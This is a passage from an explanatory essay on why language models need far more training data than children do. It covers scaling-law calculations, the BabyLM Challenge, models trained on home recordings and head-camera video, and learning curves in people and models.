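Patel also argues that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, with no loss of general intelligence. That may be right about overheard conversation, which deaf people mostly miss. But sign languages are full languages, and a deaf child whose parents sign learns one at about the same age as a hearing child learns to speak.

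Most deaf children, however, have hearing parents, few of whom can already sign, and some of these children get very little language of any kind in their first years. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) compared deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language (ASL) late. Those who had learned spoken English before going deaf did well on tests of ASL grammar, while those born deaf with little early language did poorly even after many years of signing. Late exposure to a first language therefore does lasting damage to grammar, although Gwern notes that people with sensory disabilities often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems).

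Blindness removes some 20 million bits a second but leaves the ability to learn grammar intact. Missing language in early childhood removes only about 12 bits a second, yet the loss is hard to make up later. Bits are a poor measure of how useful experience is to a child. Timing also matters, and a total ignores it. The evidence from sensory loss therefore favours counting words over counting optic-nerve traffic. Counted in words, a model uses somewhere between tens of thousands and a million times as much data as a person.

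### Would a brain-sized model need less data?

Large models learn more from each token than small ones do. The brain has 100 trillion synapses. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, the brain is some 20 times larger than the largest models, based on Patel's estimate of their size. That difference in size alone may explain why people need less data.

A scaling law allows a rough test. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

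L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, the model's average error per token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not fully predictable. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the results. The term with *N* is the error added by the model's finite size, and the term with *D* is the error added by finite data.

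The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. For a given cost, the loss is lowest when a 1 per cent increase in *N* would help exactly as much as a 1 per cent increase in *D*. According to the formula, that happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point the model-size penalty is *β*/*α* times the data penalty, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the model become infinitely large. Its size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to fill the whole amount without raising the loss. If *D*′ is the smaller quantity of data that is now enough, then

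B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, which gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann's values, *α* = 0.339 and *β* = 0.285, an infinitely large model would need 8.5 times less data than the best model of ordinary size. Patel's figure of a roughly tenfold reduction comes from this result.

Hoffmann's constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their fit was clearly better, and Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The correction lowers the recommended number of training tokens per parameter from about 70 to about 20. It hardly changes the saving, which is 7.1 with the new values of *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366.

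A brain-sized model would save less data than an infinite one. Increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 20 cuts the data needed by a factor of about four, with either set of constants. Many neuroscientists think that a synapse is equivalent to many parameters, but even an infinite model would cut the data by a factor of only seven or eight, while the gap is a factor of 54,000.

### What the derivation assumes

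The factor of 7.1 applies to a model whose size and data are in the ideal proportion, and many models are far from that. Developers often train small models on much more data than the ideal proportion because small models are cheaper to run. Meta used the same 15 trillion tokens for the Llama 3.1 models with 405 billion and 8 billion parameters. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match the 405-billion-parameter model with 11 times less data and the 8-billion-parameter model with about 170 times less. So Patel's tenfold limit is too strict for some of the models people use. But even to match the smaller model, the infinite model would need 90 billion tokens, over 300 times a person's 280 million.

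The formula could also have the wrong form. It adds the two penalties together, which assumes that the value of more data does not depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that this makes the predictions wrong by several per cent when a model has very little or very much data for its size. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power *k* before adding *E*. Setting *k* to 1 would give the Chinchilla law, but in their two main sets of training runs *k* was well below 1. The same equation still gives the best ratio of size to data, and therefore the saving. With their exponents, the saving is 7.7 for one set of runs and 2.7 for the other. Refitting the ordinary Chinchilla law to the same runs gives 14 and 8.

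That spread gives a fair idea of how reliable such numbers are. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), however, found that Chinchilla's recommended split of a compute budget between model size and data held up under various changes to the analysis. None of these fits yields a data saving by a factor of thousands.

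A more serious problem is that Hoffmann's models had far more data for their size than a person, who has about three tokens of language for every million synapses. The formula already fits badly at the low end of the models' range, so Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the least data for their size, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these runs had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models with a similar computing budget. If anything, this weakens the brain-size argument, because large networks given little data did worse than expected.

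Taken literally, the corrected formula predicts that an infinitely large model trained on 280 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.5, while a model with just 70 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens should reach 3.3. People clearly learn more than that from a lifetime of language. But loss is an odd way to measure a person. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, predicts the next token better than people do, though people do better on most other things. The formula shows how much text this kind of network needs to get good at prediction, but it can't place a person on the same curve. Patel concludes roughly the same thing when he says that people must be on a different curve.

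Gwern mentions people who had half their brain removed in early childhood and developed surprisingly well, which is puzzling if people need less data than models because they have more synapses. These cases don't refute that explanation, because half a brain still has about ten times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters.

### A different recipe for large networks

All of these scaling laws describe networks trained in roughly the usual way. Gwern replies to the brain-size calculation that a very large network that was also trained differently might learn quite differently from a small amount of data, in which case the earlier curves would not apply.

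The idea starts from an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long after it has memorised them, the network sometimes starts getting new examples right, because it has learned a general method. Gwern suspects that ordinary models stop at something like the memorising stage, because they are trained on so much text that a huge collection of memorised facts and shortcuts works well enough.

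Gwern therefore proposes training a network of 10 to 100 trillion parameters or more on about 100 million words of very varied text, with nearly all repetition removed. The size of each adjustment to the weights would rise and fall in cycles, so that large changes repeatedly move the network away from its current solution and small ones let it settle into a better one. For most of its training, the model would look like a failure because it would remember few facts and score badly on any test that rewards knowing them.

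Nobody has trained a network like this, and Gwern calls the proposal speculative. A first test could use only the hardest 0.1 per cent of arithmetic problems, where memorised shortcuts are least useful. If errors on those problems fell faster as the network grew than they do with ordinary training, the new method would eventually do better, even if it started out much worse. Until someone shows this, the calculation with the Chinchilla law remains the better guide to what size alone can do.

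### Getting more from the same text

Less drastic methods already save some data. The simplest is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes are almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that each pass adds less, and by their formula, the total value levels off at about 16 times that of a single pass. People also go over the same material repeatedly, and a child may ask for the same story every night for a month.

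Kim and colleagues (2025) tested some of Gwern's ingredients more directly. They asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, not far from a person's lifetime total at 18. When they trained larger networks with many passes through the text and the usual settings, the models eventually started to memorise it and got worse at predicting anything new. Making the penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual prevented this. The researchers then averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimated that the full combination, at its limit, would match their standard method with about a fifth of the data.

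Other methods generate extra training data. Yang and colleagues (2025) used pairs of similar documents from the original corpus to train a model to take one document and write another on a related theme. Adding the model's output to the training data produced up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have produced. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained models on 160 million tokens of non-linguistic patterns generated by simple random rules, which the models had to work out to predict the next token. The models then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and starting with these patterns worked better than starting with ten times as many tokens of web text.

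These savings can't be multiplied together because they overlap. Kim's factor of five, for instance, already includes repetition and larger networks. But even if the savings were independent, and a developer could combine an infinitely large model (7 times), unlimited repetition (16 times) and Kim's method (5 times), they would reduce the data needed by a factor of 560. A model that now needs 15 trillion tokens would still need 27 billion, nearly a hundred times what a person hears and reads by the age of 18.

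## What does a model learn from a child's amount of language?

Scaling-law calculations start from models trained on far more text than any person reads and extrapolate down to the amount of language a child gets. A simpler method is to train a model on that amount and see what it learns. If a child and a model get the same input and end up with different abilities, the amount of data can't explain the difference, so it must come from what each starts with or how each learns.

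In practice, a model's input never exactly matches a child's. Most of these models are trained on transcripts, while a child hears a voice, sees the speaker's face and can ask for things. A model may therefore fail because of something the transcripts leave out. Successes are easier to interpret. If a network without built-in grammar learns a rule of English from 10 million words, those words contain enough information to learn the rule, and we don't have to assume that children inherit it. But children may still learn it in another way, or inherit part of it.

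### The BabyLM challenge

Much of this research centres on the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words or, in a smaller track, 10 million. The larger limit is roughly the number of words a young teenager has heard, since the organisers' figures imply a total of somewhat under 140 million by age 13. At the rates Frank gives, a child takes between ten months and eight years to hear 10 million words.

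Entrants may use any text that fits the budget, but the organisers also supply a corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists its contents: 29 million words of talk recorded with young children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from an encyclopedia in simple English, and about 9 million of adult conversation. Less than a third of the corpus is therefore the kind of speech that small children mostly hear. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a cleaned version for the 2026 round, because researchers had found a higher share of toxic and hateful sentences in the corpus than in the text used to train BERT, a much larger Google model from 2018.

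Models usually go through their training text several times. In the 2024 round, extra passes raised scores, so from 2025 the organisers allowed no more than ten passes. They thought it implausible that a child has the same experience dozens or hundreds of times.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests cover understanding (for instance, whether one sentence follows from another), everyday knowledge, and keeping track of which objects are in which box. In 2025 the organisers added tests of how closely models resemble people. One checks whether people read a word more slowly when the model gave it a low probability, and another checks whether the model forms the past tense of invented verbs as people do.

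Entrants submitted 32 models in 2025. The table below lists the winners of the two text tracks and two older designs the organisers trained for comparison. The likeness score averages several measures of agreement with human data and can be negative.

| Words of training text | Model | Language tasks | Likeness to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | GPT-2 (comparison) | 49.1 | 19.8 |
| 10 million | GPT-BERT (comparison) | 57.3 | 9.5 |
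| 10 million | AMLM-Hard-Decay (won on tasks) | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| 10 million | MoEP (won on likeness) | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| 100 million | GPT-2 (comparison) | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| 100 million | GPT-BERT (comparison) | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| 100 million | Simple Diffusion (won on tasks) | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| 100 million | CLASS-IT (won on likeness) | 52.9 | 20.4 |

GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns to predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, while also learning to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. AMLM-Hard-Decay and Simple Diffusion are variations on the hidden-word task. MoEP divides the network into specialised modules, and CLASS-IT adds fine-tuning on instructions.

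Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words raised the task scores of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT by about six points each. Replacing GPT-2 with GPT-BERT on the same amount of text raised scores by about eight points. GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words therefore outscored GPT-2 trained on 100 million. At this scale, the better method reduced the data needed by more than a factor of ten, a larger reduction than most techniques for large models have produced. However, GPT-2 is a deliberately simple baseline, and a reduction seen at 10 million words may be smaller at 10 trillion.

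Progress since GPT-BERT has been slow. In 2025, no new entry beat it in the 100-million-word track, and AMLM-Hard-Decay beat it by only one point in the 10-million-word track. Choshen and colleagues kept GPT-BERT as the model to beat in 2026, when they also added a track that divides 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese. Models with higher task scores also tended to be more like people, except in the 10-million-word track, where AMLM-Hard-Decay has the best task score in the table and the worst human-likeness score. MoEP's high human-likeness score comes largely from one measure, how well the order in which it learns words matches the ages at which children learn them.

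How close the models come to people depends on the test. On BLiMP, some of the models trained on 100 million words do about as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. On the understanding tests they score below both Llama and people, and on everyday knowledge they hardly do better than guessing. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study by Askari and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker broke an unspoken rule of conversation, for example by giving too much or too little information.

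The understanding tests require fine-tuning. The organisers looked into prompting the models without worked examples instead, but concluded that models trained on so little text do not reliably learn in context. Earlier research had traced in-context learning to circuits that form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 9 to 18 times what a person takes in by age 18. This fits Buckman's comparison of pretraining to evolution fairly well. If in-context learning is a model's counterpart to learning within a lifetime, a model trained on only a lifetime's worth of text cannot yet learn that way.

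### Simple text first

Parents speak to babies in short sentences, and in longer ones as the child grows. It seems natural to teach a model in the same order. Researchers call this curriculum learning, and in 2025 it was again the most popular approach in the competition.

Attempts to improve models by sorting their training text have mostly failed. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) describes sorting by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the depth of each sentence's grammatical structure. None of these orders improved scores consistently. The winning entries changed the network or the training exercise instead.

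Letting the model's own errors set the order works better than sorting the text in advance. AMLM-Hard-Decay, for example, more often hides the words that the model currently predicts badly, so the exercise changes as the model improves. This may be because a fixed order is based on what people find difficult, which may have little to do with what a network finds difficult at that moment. The failure of sorted text is therefore weak evidence about children, since a parent can see that a particular child has understood and move on.

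Adding images to the text has not helped either. In the separate track for models that learn from both, no entry beat the comparison models in 2024 or 2025. In 2026 the organisers merged this track into the text tracks, along with a short-lived track in which a larger model gave feedback.

### Which grammar ten million words can teach

Grammar has attracted the most attention because of Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. He argued that the sentences a child hears are consistent with countless grammars, yet children all settle on much the same one, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Some researchers think language models refute this argument because they learn grammar without such constraints, but a model that needed trillions of words is weak evidence about how a child learns from far fewer. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children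 process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

Models learn a good deal of grammar within that limit. ELC-BERT, which won the first BabyLM Challenge, scored 80 per cent on the grammar test BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 85 per cent after 100 million. GPT-BERT reached 86 per cent with 100 million. In another series of models, scores rose from 59 per cent with 1 million words to 73 with 10 million and 80 with 100 million. Individual people agree with the official answers nearly 90 per cent of the time, and a group's majority verdict agrees 96 per cent of the time.

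Most of the learning, then, takes place in the first 10 million words. BLiMP covers 12 families of common patterns, including subject-verb agreement, agreement between words like "this" or "these" and their nouns, and irregular verb forms. Bazin and colleagues give an average for all 12, so we can't say exactly which patterns a model has mastered at 10 million words. They report that more text mostly strengthens what a model can already do. Areas where models do badly with 10 million words remain weak with 100 million.

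Yes/no questions are the standard example of a weak area. To turn "The boy who can swim is tall" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front: "Is the boy who can swim tall?" The rule for which verb moves depends on the structure of the sentence. A learner who had heard only simple sentences might instead have concluded that only word order matters and that the first verb like "is" or "can" moves, which would give "Can the boy who swim is tall?" Both rules produce the same result for "The boy is tall", so the learner couldn't tell from simple sentences which one is right.

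Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on 9.6 million words of talk with children, and taught them to form questions from sentences for which a rule based on structure and a rule based on word order give the same answer. When tested on sentences for which the answers differ, the transformer followed the structural rule 26 per cent of the time and the LSTM 15 per cent. Both had usually learned the rule based on word order.

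Lan and colleagues (2024) tested the same two networks on rarer constructions. In "Which letter did you burn without opening?", the letter is both what someone burned and what they didn't open. English allows the missing object after "opening" only because the object of "burn" is missing too, so "Which letter did you burn the envelope without opening?" is ungrammatical. The transformer picked the correct sentence in 31 per cent of such pairs and the LSTM in 49 per cent, when guessing would give 50. On questions with two linked verbs, like "Which song did she write and record?", the transformer got 69 per cent and the LSTM 21.

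More text has not solved the problem so far. Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test from the constructions that linguists cite most often in the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate, and gave it to GPT-2 models trained on 10, 30 and 50 million words of mostly child-oriented text. A five-year-old has heard about 50 million words. The models scored 65, 64 and 69 per cent overall. On forming yes/no questions, they scored barely above chance with all three amounts of text. On questions with words like "who" and "what", more text did not help and sometimes lowered the score.

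Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models neither refute nor confirm the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. That seems right, and the models that failed these harder tests may have failed because of their designs, which also do worse on BLiMP. With 100 million words, GPT-2 scores 75 per cent on BLiMP, 11 points below GPT-BERT. Bazin and colleagues have no scores for GPT-BERT on yes/no questions. If it passed, that would show that a child's amount of text is enough.

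They give more weight to another result, that models trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children scored 61 per cent on BLiMP, the same as models trained on as much Wikipedia text. They argue that if a network learned as a child does, it should matter whether the text resembles what children hear. The evidence is mixed, though, because child-oriented text did help in Yang's test, where models trained on 10 million words of it scored 65 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the same amount of Wikipedia.

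### One family's words

A corpus of film subtitles and children's books does not match the language any one child hears. Other researchers have trained models on recordings from particular homes, which also lets them compare one child's input with another's.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children, aged 6 to 36 months, had worn a head camera at home. Each family supplied between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts and another on the whole collection. They trained each model from five different random starts and tested only with words that occurred somewhere in the recordings.

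On a grammar test like BLiMP but with a young child's vocabulary, GPT-2 averaged 55 per cent when trained on language from one family and 67 per cent when trained on language from all 20. It stayed between 50 and 51 per cent, the same as guessing, on tests of everyday knowledge and of whether a fact about birds also holds for a particular kind of bird. The models therefore began to learn grammar before they showed any sign of knowledge about the world. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home contains too little about the wider world, and that books and trips outside might provide more.

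These models were trained on much less language than the children heard. The average family's transcript contained 142,000 tokens, which a child would hear in anywhere from a few days to about a month. The results show which abilities emerge first as a model gets more of this kind of text, but not what a model would learn from a child's full experience.

Quantity doesn't fully explain the differences between families, because models trained on transcripts of similar length scored several points apart. Adding families while keeping the total number of tokens constant did not reliably improve the models. The best predictors of a good model included how strongly each word predicts the next and how varied the grammatical patterns are. Studies of children have also found that the variety of speech matters as well as the amount.

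Feng and colleagues also compared how well the models predicted individual words with the ages at which children learn them. The words that the models predicted well tended to be ones that children learn early. But how often each word occurs predicted those ages at least as well, so the models added nothing to the explanation.

### A thousand days of sound

Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, came much closer to recording everything a child hears. For their First 1,000 Days project, based at Princeton, they put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day until the children were nearly three. They have built models for eight of the children, using 1,900 to 6,600 hours of audio, or 6 to 27 million words, per child.

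Their model learns from sound, so it has to find where one word ends and the next begins. One part of the network sorts 20-millisecond slices of sound into 512 types, and another learns to predict which type comes next. The network gets the speech in the order the child heard it, one day at a time, starting with two hours a day and rising to eight by the age of 14 months. Each simulated night, it trains again on speech from earlier days, with recent days coming up most often.

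The researchers simplified the audio considerably by transcribing the recordings and having a speech program read the transcripts aloud in clear female voices, one of them matched to the child's mother. The model therefore never had to make out a sentence over a running tap or when two people talked at once.

After 12 to 15 months of simulated time, the models could tell apart almost all of the 39 English speech sounds. They then learned thousands of words, and their progress through a standard list of 649 early words closely followed the parents' reports of what each child understood. On average, a model reached each vocabulary milestone within 22 days of the child.

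The close timing is partly built in, because the researchers adjusted three settings for each child. They set the pace of updating from the age at which the child understood 50 words, scheduled the prediction part's learning around the age at which the child knew half the list, and chose the number of repetitions that best fitted the child's own curve. The model is also counted as knowing a word once it has confidently predicted the word's sounds 15 times, which it can do for "ball" without connecting the sound to a ball. The parents, by contrast, reported words their child understood.

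The experiments that varied the input are more informative. They used data from one child, whom the researchers call Coral. With a tenth of each day's speech, the model had learned none of the 649 words after two simulated years. With three tenths it had learned 80, and with seven tenths it had learned about 90 per cent as many as with all the speech. Recordings that sample only occasional hours may therefore make a learner look much worse than it is, which is a reason to interpret the low scores in *Baby Scale* cautiously.

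Repetition mattered just as much. The model learned hardly any words when it heard the speech only once, and even five exposures were too few. The benefit levelled off at 25 to 30 exposures. Raviv and colleagues compare this repetition to sleep, when the brain reactivates recent experiences and may strengthen memories by doing so.

If an infant heard eight hours of speech in a day and needed 25 exposures to it, 24 of those exposures would have to come from replay during sleep. That is 192 hours of replay a night, so an infant who slept for 12 hours would have to replay speech at 16 times its normal speed. The evidence that brains replay experience doesn't show that they replay nearly that much. In this set-up, the number of updates to the weights also grows with the number of exposures, so a model without replay may have failed because it had too few updates, not because it lacked something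 like sleep. Giving it more updates on each day's speech, without replaying earlier days, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Matching words to things

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University showed that a model could begin to learn which objects words like "ball" refer to from recordings of one child's experience. The recordings came from Sam, an Australian boy who wore a head camera from time to time between the ages of six months and just over two years. According to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids* (2024), the footage ran to 61 hours, about 1 per cent of his waking life. It yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances.

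The model turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance occurred at the same moment, and less similar when they didn't. If people say "ball" often enough while Sam is looking at one, the list for the word becomes similar to the lists for pictures of balls. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* reported that the model picked the right object from four pictures 62 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

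This result was important because some psychologists had argued that any word has so many possible meanings that children must have innate help narrowing them down. A general matching procedure using 1 per cent of a child's experience was enough to learn some common nouns. But the test pictures came from Sam's own camera, so the model may have learned to recognise Sam's ball in Sam's living room more than balls in general.

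Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, used a harder test and 14 times as much video. They trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of head-camera footage from BabyView, the project that also supplied the transcripts for *Baby Scale*. The test covered simple grammar and both common and rare words from the training vocabulary, using realistic pictures and cartoons. A matching model much like Vong's scored 53.6 per cent and a model that learns to write captions scored 50.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

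The same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 per cent when they learned from a similar number of captioned photographs, so they can learn from small amounts of data. The difference is that the words fit the pictures much better in the captioned photographs than in the babies' videos. Lin and colleagues measured this fit on a scale from 0 to 1 by checking how much better real pairs of words and images match than random pairs do. The fit was 0.916 for the captioned photographs and 0.012 for the babies' videos.

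They then shuffled some of the captions. With half of the captions on the wrong photographs, the matching model still scored 64.6 per cent, and with three quarters wrong it scored 61.2. It dropped to chance only when all of them were wrong. A model can evidently learn from data with many mismatched pairs, as long as the remaining pairs fit well. In home recordings, even the good pairs are rarely as clear as a photograph and its caption, because a caption describes what is in the picture, while a parent holding a shoe is more likely to say "come on, other foot" than to name the shoe.

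Training on pictures and words together did not improve the models' language either. A network scored 72.4 per cent on a set of language tests after training on only the BabyView transcripts, and 71.4 after training on the video as well. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that children get most of their knowledge from what they see, unless children learn something from seeing that these models don't. Lin and colleagues suggest several possibilities. Speech often refers to something that happened a minute ago or is about to happen, but these models match an utterance only to what the camera shows as someone says it. Children can also follow a parent's gaze or pointing finger to the right object, and pick it up to see what it does.

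## Do people and models improve along the same curve and in the same order?

Most of the models trained on as much language as a child encounters knew less than a child does. They could still have improved along a similar curve, with large gains early and smaller ones later, or learned the same things in the same order. People who describe AI training as growing up often mean one of these similarities, and researchers have measured both.

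### Getting faster with practice

Psychologists have been timing people as they practise since at least the 1920s. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom collected results from tasks as different as reading upside-down text and rolling cigars. They argued that one formula, the power law of practice, described nearly all of them:

T = B·N^(−α)

*T* is the time a person takes on attempt number *N*, *B* is the time for the first attempt, and *α* sets how quickly the time falls. Suppose the first attempt takes 60 seconds and *α* is 0.3. The tenth attempt then takes 30 seconds, the hundredth 15 and the thousandth 7.5. Every tenfold increase in practice halves the time, so the person saves 30 seconds by the tenth attempt but only 7.5 between the hundredth and the thousandth.

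A language model's error falls along a similar curve to human practice as its training data grows. In the Chinchilla law, the error due to limited data is B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. This is Newell and Rosenbloom's formula for practice, with tokens in place of attempts. Using Hoffmann's estimate of 0.285 for *β*, ten times as much text cuts that part of the error to 52 per cent of its previous value.

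But the two formulas describe different things. A person in a practice experiment repeats one task, usually one they can already do, and gets faster at it. A model in pretraining mostly gets new text, and its average accuracy improves over a huge variety of predictions.

### What averages hide

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) argued that the power law of practice is largely a product of averaging. When they looked at people one at a time, an exponential curve usually fitted better:

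T = A + C·e^(−rN)

*A* is the fastest time the person can reach, *C* is how much time practice can save, and *r* is the learning rate. On this curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time still left to save. On a power curve, that fraction keeps shrinking, to about α/*N* by attempt *N*.

Averaging can turn one curve into the other. Imagine two learners who both start 60 seconds above their fastest possible time. One halves the excess every 5 attempts and the other every 50. Their average excess takes 13 attempts to halve, another 37 to halve again and another 50 to halve a third time. The average slows down even though each person's learning rate stays the same, because the fast learner supplies most of the early improvement and then has almost nothing left to gain.

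With more people and a wider range of learning rates, the average comes closer to a power law. The match is exact if the rates follow a gamma distribution (a hump with a long tail to the right), because the average of e^(−rN) is then (1 + N/b)^(−a), where *a* and *b* describe the spread of the rates.

The exponential law, like the power law, assumes that improvement always slows down. Evans, Brown and colleagues point out in *Refining the Law of Practice* that this isn't always true. They found that a "delayed exponential", with a slow start before the rapid gains, fit best in a clear majority of the types of experiment they re-analysed. Some learners improve less smoothly than even this curve predicts. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed long practice at a simple assembly task and found slumps and breakthroughs. It traced one slump to a mismatch between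 the person's level of skill and the set-up they were working in.

### Many sudden gains, one smooth curve

A model's loss is also an average, taken over predictions instead of people. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that the smooth fall in loss is made up of many sudden gains. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, and the model either has it or doesn't.

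The power law follows from the assumption that the *k*th most used quantum matters in a share of predictions proportional to k^−(s+1), where *s* is a positive constant. A model that has learned the *n* most used quanta still makes errors on the rest, and their shares add up to a remaining error roughly proportional to n^−s. If every quantum takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, the rarer ones need more text, and *n* grows as D^(1/(s+1)), where *D* is the amount of data. The remaining error therefore falls as D^(−s/(s+1)), which is also a power law. With *s* at 0.4, halving the error takes 5.7 times as many quanta and 11 times as much data.

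Michaud and colleagues trained a network on 500 small puzzles. In each, it had to determine whether a particular three out of 100 binary digits contained an odd number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The network made no progress on each puzzle for a while and then improved abruptly, but its average error across all the puzzles fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 tasks, in which the average error fell 22.6 times more gradually than the error on a typical task.

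The evidence from real language models is weaker. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss among groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs that the total loss had hidden. But when Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes, the error on most individual tokens fell at several sizes instead of all at once. They suggest that such tokens depend on several quanta. This may be right, but it is hard to disprove because almost any smooth curve can be divided into enough small steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quanta model usually predicts a slower fall in error over training steps than actually occurs.

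Newell and Rosenbloom explained the human curve in a similar way. They thought that people learn "chunks", patterns they can handle as a unit, and that large chunks help less often because large patterns seldom recur. A power law could therefore come from people with different learning rates, from chunks that differ in usefulness, or from a network's quanta. Finding the same curve in people and models is poor evidence that they learn in the same way.

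### Children's word learning speeds up

Practice at one task brings diminishing returns, but a child's vocabulary grows slowly at first and then very fast. Frank asked whether steady learning alone could produce this speed-up or whether children get better at learning words. He used data on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, from three American English datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Parents had marked, at least three times, which words on a standard list their child said.

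The idea behind his model is that each word is a bucket and each time the child hears the word, a drop falls in. When the bucket is full, the child has learned the word. Some words have bigger buckets, and some children fill them more efficiently. In the formula, the odds that a child says a word (the chance that they do, divided by the chance that they don't) are

odds = H · e^(ξ − δ) · (t/18)^κ

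Here *t* is the child's age in months, *ξ* the child's efficiency, *δ* the difficulty of the word and *H* the number of waking hours in a month. The important number is *κ*. If it is 1, the drops stay the same size as the child gets older, and if it is greater than 1, they get bigger.

Frank's estimates of the average *κ* ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds that the child says a given word by 2^κ, which is 2 when *κ* is 1 and about 1,500 when *κ* is 10.6. If 1 in 500 children say a word at 12 months, about 2 in 500 would say it at 24 months with a *κ* of 1, and about three quarters would with a *κ* of 10.6.

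Steady learning can't produce so sharp a change. When Frank fixed *κ* at 1 and refitted the model, the ages at which children learned these words ranged from 5 months to 21 years, compared with 14 to 35 months when *κ* could vary. As an example, he says a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo.

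He then trained 180 copies of GPT-2 on 500,000 to 24 million words of speech with children and tracked how well they predicted about 600 of the same words. The models' *κ* stayed close to 1, so each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the error that more text could still remove, whether the model had started with a little text or a lot. Children removed a growing share as they got older, though the formula itself produces part of that increase as a child approaches the end of the word list.

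Frank measured the children and the models with different formulas, which could explain some of the difference, so he also fitted the models' formula to the children. In one English dataset, this gave an estimate of 8.2, lower than his original 12.9 but still far above the models' values. Most of the drop came from averaging children who learn at different times, which flattens the curve much as it does in experiments on practice. Correcting for the averaging raised the estimate to 13.2.

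The exact exponent also depends on when we start counting experience. Frank counts from birth, which gives a two-year-old twice as much experience as a one-year-old. If useful listening began only at six months, the two-year-old would have three times as much, and an exponent of 6.7 would produce the same 1,500-fold rise. That exponent is much lower, but it still leaves a lot of acceleration to explain.

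### Why children might accelerate

Frank offers two main explanations. One is maturation. Memory and processing speed improve a lot in the first three years, so an older child can learn more from the same sentence. The other is learning to learn. A child who knows "cup" and hears "whisk" while looking at a cup and a whisk can work out that the new word refers to the whisk, and a child who knows some grammar can tell whether a new word names a thing or an action.

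Simpler input is a less likely cause. Frank cites evidence that parents do not usually closely match their speech to a child's level, and arranging text from easy to hard has helped models little. In four sets of home recordings, the number of words children heard per hour did not change much with age.

A standard language model does not mature as a child does, and Frank's models were trained on far too little text to develop in-context learning, which might have let them learn to learn. The audio models of the First 1,000 Days project did learn words at an accelerating rate, but the researchers had fitted some of the models' settings to each child's progress.

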